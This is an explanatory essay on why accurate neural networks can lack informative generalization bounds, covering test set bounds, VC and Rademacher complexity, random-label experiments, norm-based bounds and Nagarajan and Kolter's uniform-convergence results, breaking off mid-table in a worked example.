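# Test Error and Generalization Bounds: Why an Accurate Model Can Lack an Informative Guarantee

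## Test error, generalization bounds and what makes a bound informative

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and then applies it to new cases that nobody has labelled. The model is useful only if it rarely errs on those new cases, and there are two established ways to quantify its error rate. The first is to keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the fraction that the finished model gets wrong, which is its test error. The second is to use a generalization bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's error rate and holds except with some small probability that the user chooses in advance.

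For neural networks, the test error is often far below the proven upper bound on the error rate. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The networks misclassified 1.3% to 1.8% of the test images, but the upper bounds that Dziugaite and Roy proved for randomized versions of the same networks ranged from 16% to 22%. As far as they knew, these were the first bounds below 100% computed for a modern network with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Other theorems give bounds like 900% for equally accurate networks. If all these bounds are true, what is such a bound good for, and why can it be so far from the error rate it limits?

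### Risk, training error and the general form of a bound

We want to know a model's risk, the probability that it mislabels a new example from the distribution that produced its data. (Langford calls this the true error, and others call it the generalization error or the population loss.) Risk can't be observed directly. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Generalization in Classification*, compares it to the average height of a large population, which one can only estimate from a sample unless one measures everyone. Test error is such an estimate. Training error, the fraction of the training examples that the model gets wrong, is a much worse estimate because training directly reduces it. A program that memorizes its training examples and guesses on everything else has zero training error but the same risk as guessing. The generalization gap is the difference between risk and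 training error, and for this program it is as large as it can reasonably get.

Most generalization bounds have the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

risk ≤ training error + complexity term.

The complexity term measures how much freedom the learning procedure had to fit chance patterns in its training sample. It grows with some measure of the model's flexibility, or with how far training moved the model from its starting point, and it shrinks as the number of examples rises. A model's certificate is the value of the right-hand side for that model and dataset. For large networks the training error is usually close to zero (Dziugaite and Roy's digit networks misclassified at most 0.2% of their training images), so nearly the whole certificate comes from the complexity term.

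The confidence parameter δ refers to randomness in the data, since the model's risk is a fixed number once training ends. Setting δ = 0.05 means that if we repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, the bound would fall below the risk in at most one run out of twenty. We can't tell from a single run whether its bound has failed.

The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes independence as the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and adds that the strength of all his results depends on how correct it is. His running example, predicting rain, does not fully satisfy it because tomorrow's weather depends on today's, though days far apart are nearly independent.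 Test error relies on the i.i.d. assumption as much as a bound does. If the model is later used on a different population, both the test error and the bound still describe its error on the original one.

### Vacuous, non-vacuous and tight

A vacuous bound rules out only what could be ruled out without data, but researchers use two thresholds for calling a bound vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, report the common requirement that a bound be below 100%, since error cannot exceed 100% by definition. Recent work mostly follows that convention. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives a bound above 100% as its example of a vacuous one, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous if it exceeds the largest value the loss can take. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to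 be Found*, are stricter and count a bound as vacuous if it implies nothing better than guessing labels at random.

The choice between the two definitions matters more when there are fewer classes. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the definitions differ only for certificates between 90% and 100%. With two, guessing is wrong half the time, so a certificate of 70% is non-vacuous under one definition and vacuous under the other. The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether the model has learned anything, but even it is lenient when one class is rare. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is wrong on only 2% of them. A certificate of 5% for a trained model would be non-vacuous under both definitions, yet it would not be evidence that training achieved anything.

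A tight bound is close to the risk, which is a separate requirement and usually a harder one to meet. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound tight when the difference between the two sides of the inequality is small. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) wanted a convention that people could apply to published numbers, so in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* they proposed calling a certificate tight when it has the same order of magnitude as the best test errors in the literature for that dataset.

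A bound can be tight under one of these definitions and loose under the other. The order-of-magnitude definition compares ratios, so if the best known test error is 20%, a bound of 40% would presumably count as tight despite being twenty points higher. If the best is 0.2%, a bound of 3% would not, although it is less than three points higher. The proposal also compares the bound with the test error of the best model anyone has reported, which may not be the model the bound covers. A bound that exactly matches a mediocre model's risk may therefore not count as tight, so the definition partly measures accuracy. The difference between a bound and the risk of the model it covers is a cleaner way to measure tightness separately from accuracy.

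On either reading, Dziugaite and Roy's 16% is non-vacuous, because guessing on their two-class task gives 50%, and it is not tight.

### Three senses of "informative"

People want different things from an informative bound. In the most literal sense, an informative bound is a number close to the risk, so someone who reads "at most 3%" learns roughly how often the model will fail.

A second desirable property of a bound is that it ranks models correctly. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things that a good theory of generalization should deliver. Four of them require the predicted error to rise and fall with the true error as one changes the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture, or the training algorithm. Numerical closeness to the true error is a separate item on their list, because a bound can have either property without the other. A bound that always equaled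 thirty times the true error would order every pair of models correctly, but it would exceed 100% for any model with a true error above 3.4%. Conversely, a bound that is always within two percentage points of the true error can easily misorder two models that differ by half a point. Valle-Pérez and Louis let the importance of each item depend on the purpose. Someone searching for a better architecture may care most about the ranking of architectures, while a theorist may care more about a rigorous proof.

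The remaining sense of "informative" is explanatory, and it draws many theorists to the subject. Gastpar and colleagues grant that one can always bound the risk with a held-out validation set, but they call this a post hoc measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. They want a bound to provide a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave across a wide range of conditions and helps in designing new ones. Dziugaite and Roy connect this sense to the literal one, arguing that a bound must at least be non-vacuous to explain why a network generalizes. Proving that the error is at most 900% does not imply that the network generalizes at all. A non-vacuous bound does seem necessary for a complete explanation, but it is clearly not sufficient, since the held-out bound is the tightest in common use and does not explain why the network generalizes.

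### The test set bound

That certificate is the test set bound, which needs no complexity term. Langford argues in his tutorial that it should become the standard way to report classification results. One fixes the classifier, then draws m fresh labelled examples and counts the errors, k.

Since the classifier no longer changes and the examples are independent, every example amounts to a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "error" with probability R, the risk. The error count then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of k or fewer errors is

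Bin(m, k, R) = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of (m choose j) · R^j · (1 − R)^(m − j).

This probability falls as R rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to get away with so few mistakes. So, having seen k errors, one can ask which error rates remain credible. Keep every value p for which Bin(m, k, p) is at least δ, and take the largest:

ceiling = max { p : Bin(m, k, p) ≥ δ }.

The proof takes two steps. First, the upper bound fails only if the risk R exceeds it, and in that case a classifier with risk R had a probability below δ of making k or fewer errors on the test set. Second, for any R, the total probability of drawing such a test set is at most δ. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it applies whether the classifier has ten parameters or ten billion.

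Langford calls this binomial tail bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, unless the true error is very small, it fails in a fraction δ of cases and not fewer, so it cannot be tightened. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) also describes it as tight among test set bounds when each prediction is either right or wrong.

Many people use a looser version, the Chernoff form. It relies on a measure of how far apart two error rates q and p lie,

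kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate. Chernoff's inequality states that Bin(m, k, p) is at most e^(−m · kl(k/m, p)) whenever p exceeds k/m. Setting that expression equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(k/m, R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m,

and the ceiling is the largest R that satisfies it. The Chernoff form has one advantage over the exact tail: it also covers losses that take any value between 0 and 1. A further simplification replaces kl(q, p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)², which leaves a formula one can work out on a pocket calculator: R ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

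At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. A digit classifier that makes 150 errors on 10,000 fresh images has a test error of 1.5%. Another classifier makes no errors on 300 examples. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.99%. The approximation ln(1/δ)/m gives 3/300, or 1%.

| Form of the test set bound | 150 errors in 10,000 | No errors in 300 |
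|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 1.72% | 0.99% |
| Chernoff | 1.82% | 0.99% |
| Square root | 2.72% | 7.07% |

The Chernoff form adds a tenth of a point to the bound in one case and nothing in the other. The square-root form is seven times too high when there are no errors. Its margin shrinks only as 1/√m, as if the error count were always as noisy as it is for a classifier with an error rate near 50%, but the count varies much less when errors are rare. Dive into Deep Learning uses the same worst case in its rule of thumb that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point takes 10,000 test examples, or 15,000 for a guarantee valid for finite samples. At an error rate of 1.5%, the 10,000 images in the table give a much smaller margin of about 0.2 points.

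Langford wrote partly to argue against another habit, reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations as if the errors followed a normal distribution. This does little harm when there are 150 errors. But when there are none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies that the classifier is perfect, whether it was tested on 300 examples or three.

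Held-out data can give a lower limit on the true error rate as well as an upper one. Applying the same argument to the upper tail gives a lower limit of about 1.3% for the classifier with 150 errors. The two limits hold together with 90% confidence.

The proof requires that the classifier not depend on the test examples, a condition that is easy to break. Following Langford, *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) presents the setup as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner hands over a finished classifier, and the verifier evaluates it on data not used to train it. Repeatedly using one test set to choose among models weakens this independence. Another drawback is that examples held back for the verifier cannot be used to train the model.

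### Why training data need a complexity term

Using training errors in the same formula would avoid that drawback, but the result would not be a valid bound. The coin-toss argument applies to a classifier chosen beforehand, whereas training selects a classifier because it did well on these examples. For instance, the memorizer makes no errors on 300 training examples, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1%, but its true error rate is the same as that of random guessing.

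Langford's Occam's razor bound is the simplest theorem that lets the same training data both select a classifier and bound its error. Before seeing any data, the learner divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the classifiers that training might return. Each classifier then gets a test set bound computed with its share of δ. With a million candidates and equal shares, zero errors on 300 training examples gives an upper bound of about 5.4% on the true error, compared with 1% for a single classifier fixed in advance. The additional 4.4 points are a complexity term in its simplest form, the increase in the bound that comes from choosing among many candidates. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights has far more than a million possible settings.

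### Accuracy and slack

A certificate can therefore be large for two unrelated reasons. Call the difference between the certificate and the risk the slack. Then, by definition,

certificate = risk + slack.

The risk depends on the model and the data distribution. The slack in a bound depends on the theorem, the amount of data, and how well the theorem's measure of complexity suits the model. Both low-risk and high-risk models can have bounds with small or large slack.

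| | Ceiling close to the risk | Ceiling far above the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Frozen network, 150 errors on 10,000 fresh images: test error 1.5%, ceiling 1.7% | Dziugaite and Roy's randomized digit network: test error 3.4%, ceiling 16.1% |
| High risk | Coin flipper on a two-class task: risk 50%, ceiling 50% | Dziugaite and Roy's network trained on random labels: test error about 50%, ceiling above 100% |

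A program that ignores the image and tosses a fair coin errs with a probability of exactly one half on every example, whatever the true label. One can therefore certify its 50% error rate with no data and no chance of failure. This bound has zero slack, so no bound could be tighter, yet it is vacuous by Gastpar and colleagues' definition because it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe tightness as a stronger requirement than non-vacuity. If a tight bound is one close to the true error, and a vacuous bound is one no better than chance, that holds only for models that do clearly better than guessing.

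Gastpar and colleagues consider a learning algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier. Because the training examples don't influence the choice of classifier, they serve as a test set, and the training error estimates the risk very well. Langford's forecaster, which always predicts "no rain", is an example. It makes 38 errors in 100 examples, and the exact calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 47% for its true error rate. The interval is reasonably narrow for so little data, even though the forecaster is poor.

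The bottom right corner of the table shows how little the training error can contribute to the bound. Dziugaite and Roy trained one network on randomly assigned labels. Its training error was only 0.7%, but it got 50.8% of the test images wrong. For the randomized version of this network, the complexity term alone was 135%. A network of the same shape trained on the true labels had a similar training error, 0.1%, but a test error of only 1.8%.

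The slack cannot be observed because it depends on the unknown risk, so in practice one estimates it as the certificate minus the test error. For the digit network in the table, this gives 16.1 − 3.4 = 12.7 points, or nearly four fifths of the certificate. The estimate has the same sampling error as the test error. With 10,000 test images, that is a few tenths of a point, which hardly matters next to 12.7 but would obscure the difference between two certificates that each lie within a quarter of a point of the risk.

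A certificate is the sum of the risk and the slack. When the bound holds, the slack cannot be negative, so a low certificate means a low risk. A high certificate does not imply a high risk, because a model with a certificate of 16% could err 15% of the time under a tight bound or 3% of the time under a loose one. This matters most when comparing models. Suppose one model has a risk of 2% and a slack of 14 points, and another has a risk of 8% and a slack of 2 points. Their certificates are 16% and 10%, so anyone who chooses the model with the lower certificate will get the one that makes four times as many mistakes.

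## Why bounds based on model capacity say nothing about accurate networks

Choosing among a million candidate classifiers added 4.4 percentage points to Langford's Occam's razor bound. Training a neural network means choosing among far more, one for every setting of its weights. Traditional bounds have a complexity term that grows with the richness of this whole collection, which theorists call the capacity of the model class. These bounds are correct, but for a network that errs on 2% of new examples, they can be several hundred percent.

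### One guarantee for every classifier in the class

The starting point is Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the square-root form of the test set bound. For one classifier fixed in advance, the probability that its risk exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Now suppose the class contains N classifiers. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any of the N classifiers has a gap larger than t is at most N · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

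generalization gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for all N classifiers at once. It therefore holds for whichever one training returns, no matter how training made the choice. Textbooks such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) call a guarantee of this kind uniform convergence.

Because N enters through its logarithm, a large class can be surprisingly cheap. Doubling the number of classifiers adds only 0.69 to the numerator. With a million classifiers and 300 examples, the formula allows a gap of 16.7 points at 95% confidence. (The exact calculation gave 5.4% for a classifier with no training errors, where the square-root form is much looser.)

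Neural networks have so many possible settings that even the logarithm of their number is too large for a useful bound. One of the digit networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained had 471,000 parameters, learned from 55,000 images, and had a test error of 1.8%. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the network has 2^15,072,000 possible settings, and ln N is about 10.4 million. Dividing by 2n = 110,000 gives 95, and the square root of that is about 9.7. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound of about 970% on the network's error rate for new images, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

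Few of the obvious ways to tighten the bound help. The confidence parameter contributes only 3 to a numerator of 10.4 million, so accepting a higher chance of failure has almost no effect. Storing each parameter in a single bit would still give 172%. At 32 bits per parameter, the gap term would need 5.2 million training images to fall below 100%, and about two billion to fall below 5%.

For a classifier with no training errors, the exact calculation behind the 5.4% figure gives a sharper bound, 1 − (δ/N)^(1/n). This bound can never exceed 100%, so the 970% figure comes partly from Hoeffding's approximation. But for a network of this size, the sharper bound is less than one part in 10^82 below 100%, so it is uninformative even though it would count as non-vacuous under the lenient definition.

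### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting parameter settings overstates how many classifiers a network can represent, since many settings produce the same classifier. It also fails when the parameters are real-valued, because the count is then infinite. The usual remedy is to count how many different ways the class of classifiers can label a finite set of points.

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with two labels, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's three corners, but any four points have some labelling that no line can produce.

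By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, if a class has VC dimension d and there are n > d examples, the number of labellings it can produce grows only like a power of n instead of doubling with each new example. The ln N in the union bound then becomes roughly d · ln n, and the gap is of order √(d · ln n / n). The bound is vacuous unless n is much larger than d.

VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, but it does not measure that number. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. A curve that oscillates fast enough can pass above or below the axis in any pattern at any number of suitably placed points. They also state the central theorem of the classical theory, that a class has the uniform convergence property for every data distribution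 if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Dziugaite and Roy listed the best known upper limits on the VC dimension of their digit networks, which were trained on 55,000 images. The limits ranged from 26 million for the network with 471,000 parameters to 187 million for one with 2.4 million parameters. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the VC dimension is high, but they add that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. By that estimate, 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many for an informative bound on this dataset. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units have 56,448 incoming weights, slightly more than the number of training images.

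VC dimension considers the worst possible placement of the points. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs that are actually in the sample. Toss a fair coin for each input x_i and record the result as σ_i, either +1 or −1. Then find the classifier in the class whose predictions, also +1 or −1, agree best with the tosses, and average its score over all possible tosses:

Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σ_i · h(x_i) ].

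A single fixed classifier has a Rademacher complexity of zero because it agrees with half the coin tosses on average. A class that can reproduce every sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1. For a two-class task, the gap between test and training error is at most the average complexity over samples plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), so a complexity of 1 makes the bound vacuous. Researchers can therefore test whether a Rademacher bound could be informative for a type of network by training the network on random labels and checking whether it can fit them.

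### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran essentially this test on standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They mainly used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same architectures on the same photographs with random labels. Both runs used the same settings for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights a little after each small batch of examples.

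These results come from training without weight decay or data augmentation, two common techniques for limiting overfitting. All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
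| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The errors in the last column match the 90% error of random guessing, so these networks had learned nothing they could apply to new images. They had memorized the training set almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, the Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels, although Zhang and colleagues hadn't tuned the training for that task.

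The networks still fitted their training sets when Zhang and colleagues put the pixels of each image in random order, and even when they replaced the images with pure noise. When the researchers corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks always fitted the corrupted training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. The same architecture and training method can therefore produce almost any generalization gap, depending on the labels.

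The true-label results alone are evidence against using parameter count to explain test error. The Inception network and the three-layer perceptron have about the same number of parameters and both have zero training error, but the perceptron makes more than three times as many mistakes on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorization doesn't require a very large network. A suitably built two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For 55,000 digit images of 784 pixels, that is about 111,000 weights, less than a quarter of the number in Dziugaite and Roy's network.

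### What the memorizing network rules out

These experiments do more than show that the existing capacity bounds are loose. They put a floor under every possible bound of that type.

Some theorems bound the gap between training error and risk for every data distribution, using only the model class, the number of examples and δ. Such a bound must cover CIFAR10 images with random labels, where the Inception class contains a network with zero training error and a risk of 90%. The bound must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points, except on the rare samples where it may fail. With the true labels, the class, the number of examples and δ are the same, so the bound is still at least 90 points, even for a network whose test error is 14%. A better proof can't lower it, because a smaller value would be false for the network that fit the random labels.

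Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the class is restricted to the networks that training can actually reach. This effective class might be much simpler than the full class, which includes countless functions that SGD would never find. But SGD reached the memorizing network with its ordinary settings, so the effective class contains that network too.

Uniform stability fails for a related reason. It measures how much replacing one training example can change a learning algorithm's output, and a stable algorithm has a small gap. But Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability depends only on the algorithm. It therefore has the same value for true and random labels, although the gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Weaker kinds of stability do depend on the data, but theorists have found those hard to use.

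Explicit regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions during training, could in principle make these bounds somewhat more informative, because it restricts which networks SGD can reach. In practice it did not restrict them enough. Turning on both weight decay and data augmentation lowered the Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%, a useful gain, but the network already generalized well without them. With weight decay on, the Inception network and the perceptrons still fitted random labels perfectly. Only AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them, so for that combination the experiment doesn't show that the restricted class contains a network that fits random labels.

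Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that limited capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every distribution. A network can succeed without such a guarantee if the particular distribution suits it, so its success does not contradict the classical theory. The figure of 970% and the test error of 1.8% are both correct, because the first allows for tasks that nobody wants the network to perform, such as learning random labels.

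Networks that memorize random labels still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that these networks adapt their weights to the main directions of variation in the images, and that this sometimes helped when the researchers trained them further on new images with real labels. The argument about bounds still holds because it depends only on the networks' error on new labels, which remains at chance.

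### Norm and margin bounds

The argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights. Such a bound can be high for the network that memorized noise and low for the network that learned. Norm-based bounds were the main attempt to do this. In the 1990s, Peter Bartlett had already shown for an earlier type of network that the size of the weights can matter more than their number.

The versions that drew most attention after 2016 combine the weights with the margin. For each example, a network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a negative margin is an error and a large positive one is a confident correct answer. For any chosen margin γ, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds have the form

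risk ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + C · (product of spectral norms) · (distance from initialization) / (γ · √n).

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can amplify a small change. The distance from initialization measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. C depends on the size of the inputs and on the network's depth and width. If a network amplifies little and has large margins, small changes to an input can't change its prediction, which limits its ability to memorize individual examples. Fitting random labels usually takes larger weights relative to the margins, so the bound is correctly higher for networks that memorize.

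These are still uniform convergence bounds. Each holds simultaneously for all networks up to a given norm, with a small extra term that allows the norm to depend on the data.

The idea is plausible, but the resulting bounds were disappointing. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a related bound based on the path norm, which adds up, over every path from an input to the output, the product of the absolute weights along it. With ordinary random starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began, so they shrank those weights by a factor of 400 to study it. It then became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error fell much below chance. Penalizing the path norm during training brought the bound under 100%, but only with penalties so strong that the training error settled at about 20% or 30%. Even then, the bound was no better than the 50% error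 of guessing. They note that better theorems under similar assumptions might still give useful bounds.

### Bounds that rise as the test error falls

A loose bound might still be useful if it fell as the amount of training data grew. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this by training the same kind of network on samples of different sizes.

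Their main experiment used handwritten digits and fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units each. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule holds the first term of the bound at 1% or less and keeps γ the same for every sample size, so any change in the bound comes from the weights and from n.

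As the training set size n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the two leading norm bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds rose because their numerators grew faster than the √n in their denominators. With ten times as much data, the product of spectral norms grew by a factor of about ten and the distance from initialization by a factor of at least 2.5, while √n grew by a factor of only 3.2.

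The size of the effect depended on the training setup. The table gives the factor by which each quantity changes when the amount of data increases tenfold, according to the fitted trends.

| Setup | Test error | Norm bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Main network, one example per update | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Main network, 32 examples per update | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

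The bounds rose with more data only in the first row. With 32 examples per update they fell, though more slowly than the test error, so the result is too specific to support the summary people often give, that "the bounds grow with more data". It is still a serious problem that a training choice as ordinary as batch size can change whether the bounds rise or fall. At a fixed 16,384 training examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly, so the bounds also ranked those networks wrongly.

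Nagarajan and Kolter tested several alternative explanations. Replacing γ with the median margin slowed the growth to n^0.48 but made the first term of the bound 50%, because half of the training examples have margins below the median. Wider and narrower networks showed the same growth. The norms also grew when the networks were trained with a squared-error loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance from the starting weights.

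The older parameter-counting bounds shrink as 1/√n, close to the observed rate, because the architecture fixes their numerator. Norm bounds replaced the parameter count with quantities that can differ between learning and memorizing, but those quantities grow with the amount of data.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and they constructed tasks on which they proved that even its tightest two-sided form is nearly vacuous. Their theorem covers specific tasks and training procedures, and they state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization. Later summaries sometimes overstate this theorem. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, credits them with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning. The reason it gives, that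 such sets contain models that memorize noise, comes from the random-label experiment.

### Work since 2019

Norm bounds have improved, at least for shallow networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with a single hidden layer. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance that training moved its incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weights, then add up the products. A unit that barely moved adds almost nothing to the sum. Ignoring the random starting weights makes sense because they contain no information about the labels and so aren't evidence of memorization. Their bound depends only logarithmically on the width of the network, whereas several earlier ones grew with its square root. In their experiments, it stayed below 100% for heavily overparameterized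 networks.

That is progress over the path-norm bound that became vacuous almost immediately in 2017. However, it is non-vacuous only by the lenient definition, and it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. A bound that is below 100% at one sample size also may not fall as quickly as the test error when the data grow. For deeper networks, the general assessment has changed little. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, and in other cases impossible to compute because they contain intractable constants. It calls VC bounds for deep networks intractable or vacuous.

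Other researchers have stopped trying to cover the whole parameter space. According to the survey of worst-case bounds, theorists responded to the failure of that approach by replacing the fixed set of all weight settings with smaller sets that depend on the data. One of the classical results the survey starts from is a bound that depends on the dimension of the set of weights. If the set fills the parameter space, its dimension is the number of parameters, and the bound becomes very large, as before.

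*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the random-label results were never as puzzling as they seemed, because other long-established bounds can account for them. One is the union bound with unequal shares of δ. If classifier h gets a share P(h), fixed in advance, ln N in the formula becomes ln(1/P(h)). Equal shares among 2^15,072,000 settings give 970% again. If simpler networks get larger shares, a trained network that turns out to be simple has a much lower bound. The class may still contain memorizers, since each one's tiny share makes only its own bound large. This answers the argument from random labels, because the bound no longer depends on the class alone. Whether the bound is low for a real network depends on finding a suitable P in advance.

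Sterkenburg and colleagues are warier of explanations based on simplicity. Many researchers now say that SGD tends to find simple networks among all those that fit the training data, and that this is why the networks generalize. But a model that is short in one encoding can be long in another, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links a fixed notion of individual simplicity to good generalization. The bound with unequal shares doesn't contradict them, because it is valid for every choice of P, including one that gives large shares to bizarre networks. The mathematics therefore can't determine which networks should get the large shares, and a good choice has to come from knowledge of the task or from luck.

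A more radical response is to give up on guarantees. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of work in which researchers follow the example of physics and favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a theory might predict a network's test error closely, but it would not provide a guarantee, because nothing limits how often or how badly the prediction may fail.

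People still disagree about how much the 2016 and 2019 results damaged the field. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2026, LawrenceC argues that the random-label experiment ended the hope of explaining neural networks with bounds from classical learning theory. LawrenceC admits that the title exaggerates, and limits the claim to complexity measures that ignore the data. But LawrenceC also suggests that, if VC bounds were roughly tight, a network with 100,000 parameters should be useless on new examples, which mistakes the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure.

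In a reply under the essay, Dmitry Vaintrob agreed that VC dimension is largely defunct for models trained on interesting data but doubted that this matters much for theory as a whole. He compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when partial tools explained only part of what happens in the sun but were on the right track. LawrenceC answered that physicists by then knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from, and that deep learning theory has no comparable account of how SGD produces capable networks.

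Days later LawrenceC partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), crediting research on very wide networks with cumulative progress and at least one practical success, a method for carrying training settings over from small networks to larger ones. But LawrenceC maintained that this research addresses different questions and that the two experimental papers remain "genuinely damning" for older approaches based on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes, a family of bounds for randomized networks. Some commenters proposed singular learning theory as the missing explanation. It builds on the fact that many weight settings compute the same function, so simple functions can take up more of the weight space. Others objected that it describes Bayesian learning, not SGD, and that showing how large models *can* generalize doesn't explain why they do.

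The case against bounds based on uniform convergence over a whole class seems damning. Experiments with random labels do not make a damning case against PAC-Bayes bounds, because Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds did distinguish the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels. The more serious challenge to PAC-Bayes is Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which they extend to PAC-Bayes bounds.

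## Proofs that an accurate learner may have no tight bound

A loose bound can sometimes be tightened with a better proof, but mathematicians have proved that for some accurate learning algorithms, no bound that uses only certain kinds of information can be tight. These theorems differ mainly in how much information they allow the bound to use. One covers a single proof technique, another covers any bound computed from the learned model and the sample size, and the most general covers bounds that use the training data and a full description of the algorithm.

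### An accurate classifier and the data set it gets wrong

Nagarajan and Kolter proved their theorem for a task simple enough to work through by hand. Its two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each input has two parts. The signal part equals 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise part is independent of the label and has D coordinates, each an independent normal variable with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

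The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. One step of gradient descent adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weights become 2n·u, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The classifier predicts the sign of the dot product of the weights and the input, so its answer is correct when the dot product times the true label is positive.

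For a new example, the signal contributes 2n·u · 2u = 4. The noise contributes the overlap between the example's noise vector and n unrelated ones. Unrelated random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this overlap is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier mislabels roughly one new example in 25,000.

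Suppose we reverse the sign of a training example's noise part and leave its signal and label unchanged. The noise weights contain a copy of the original noise vector, so the reversed vector contributes −32.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Score times label | Result |
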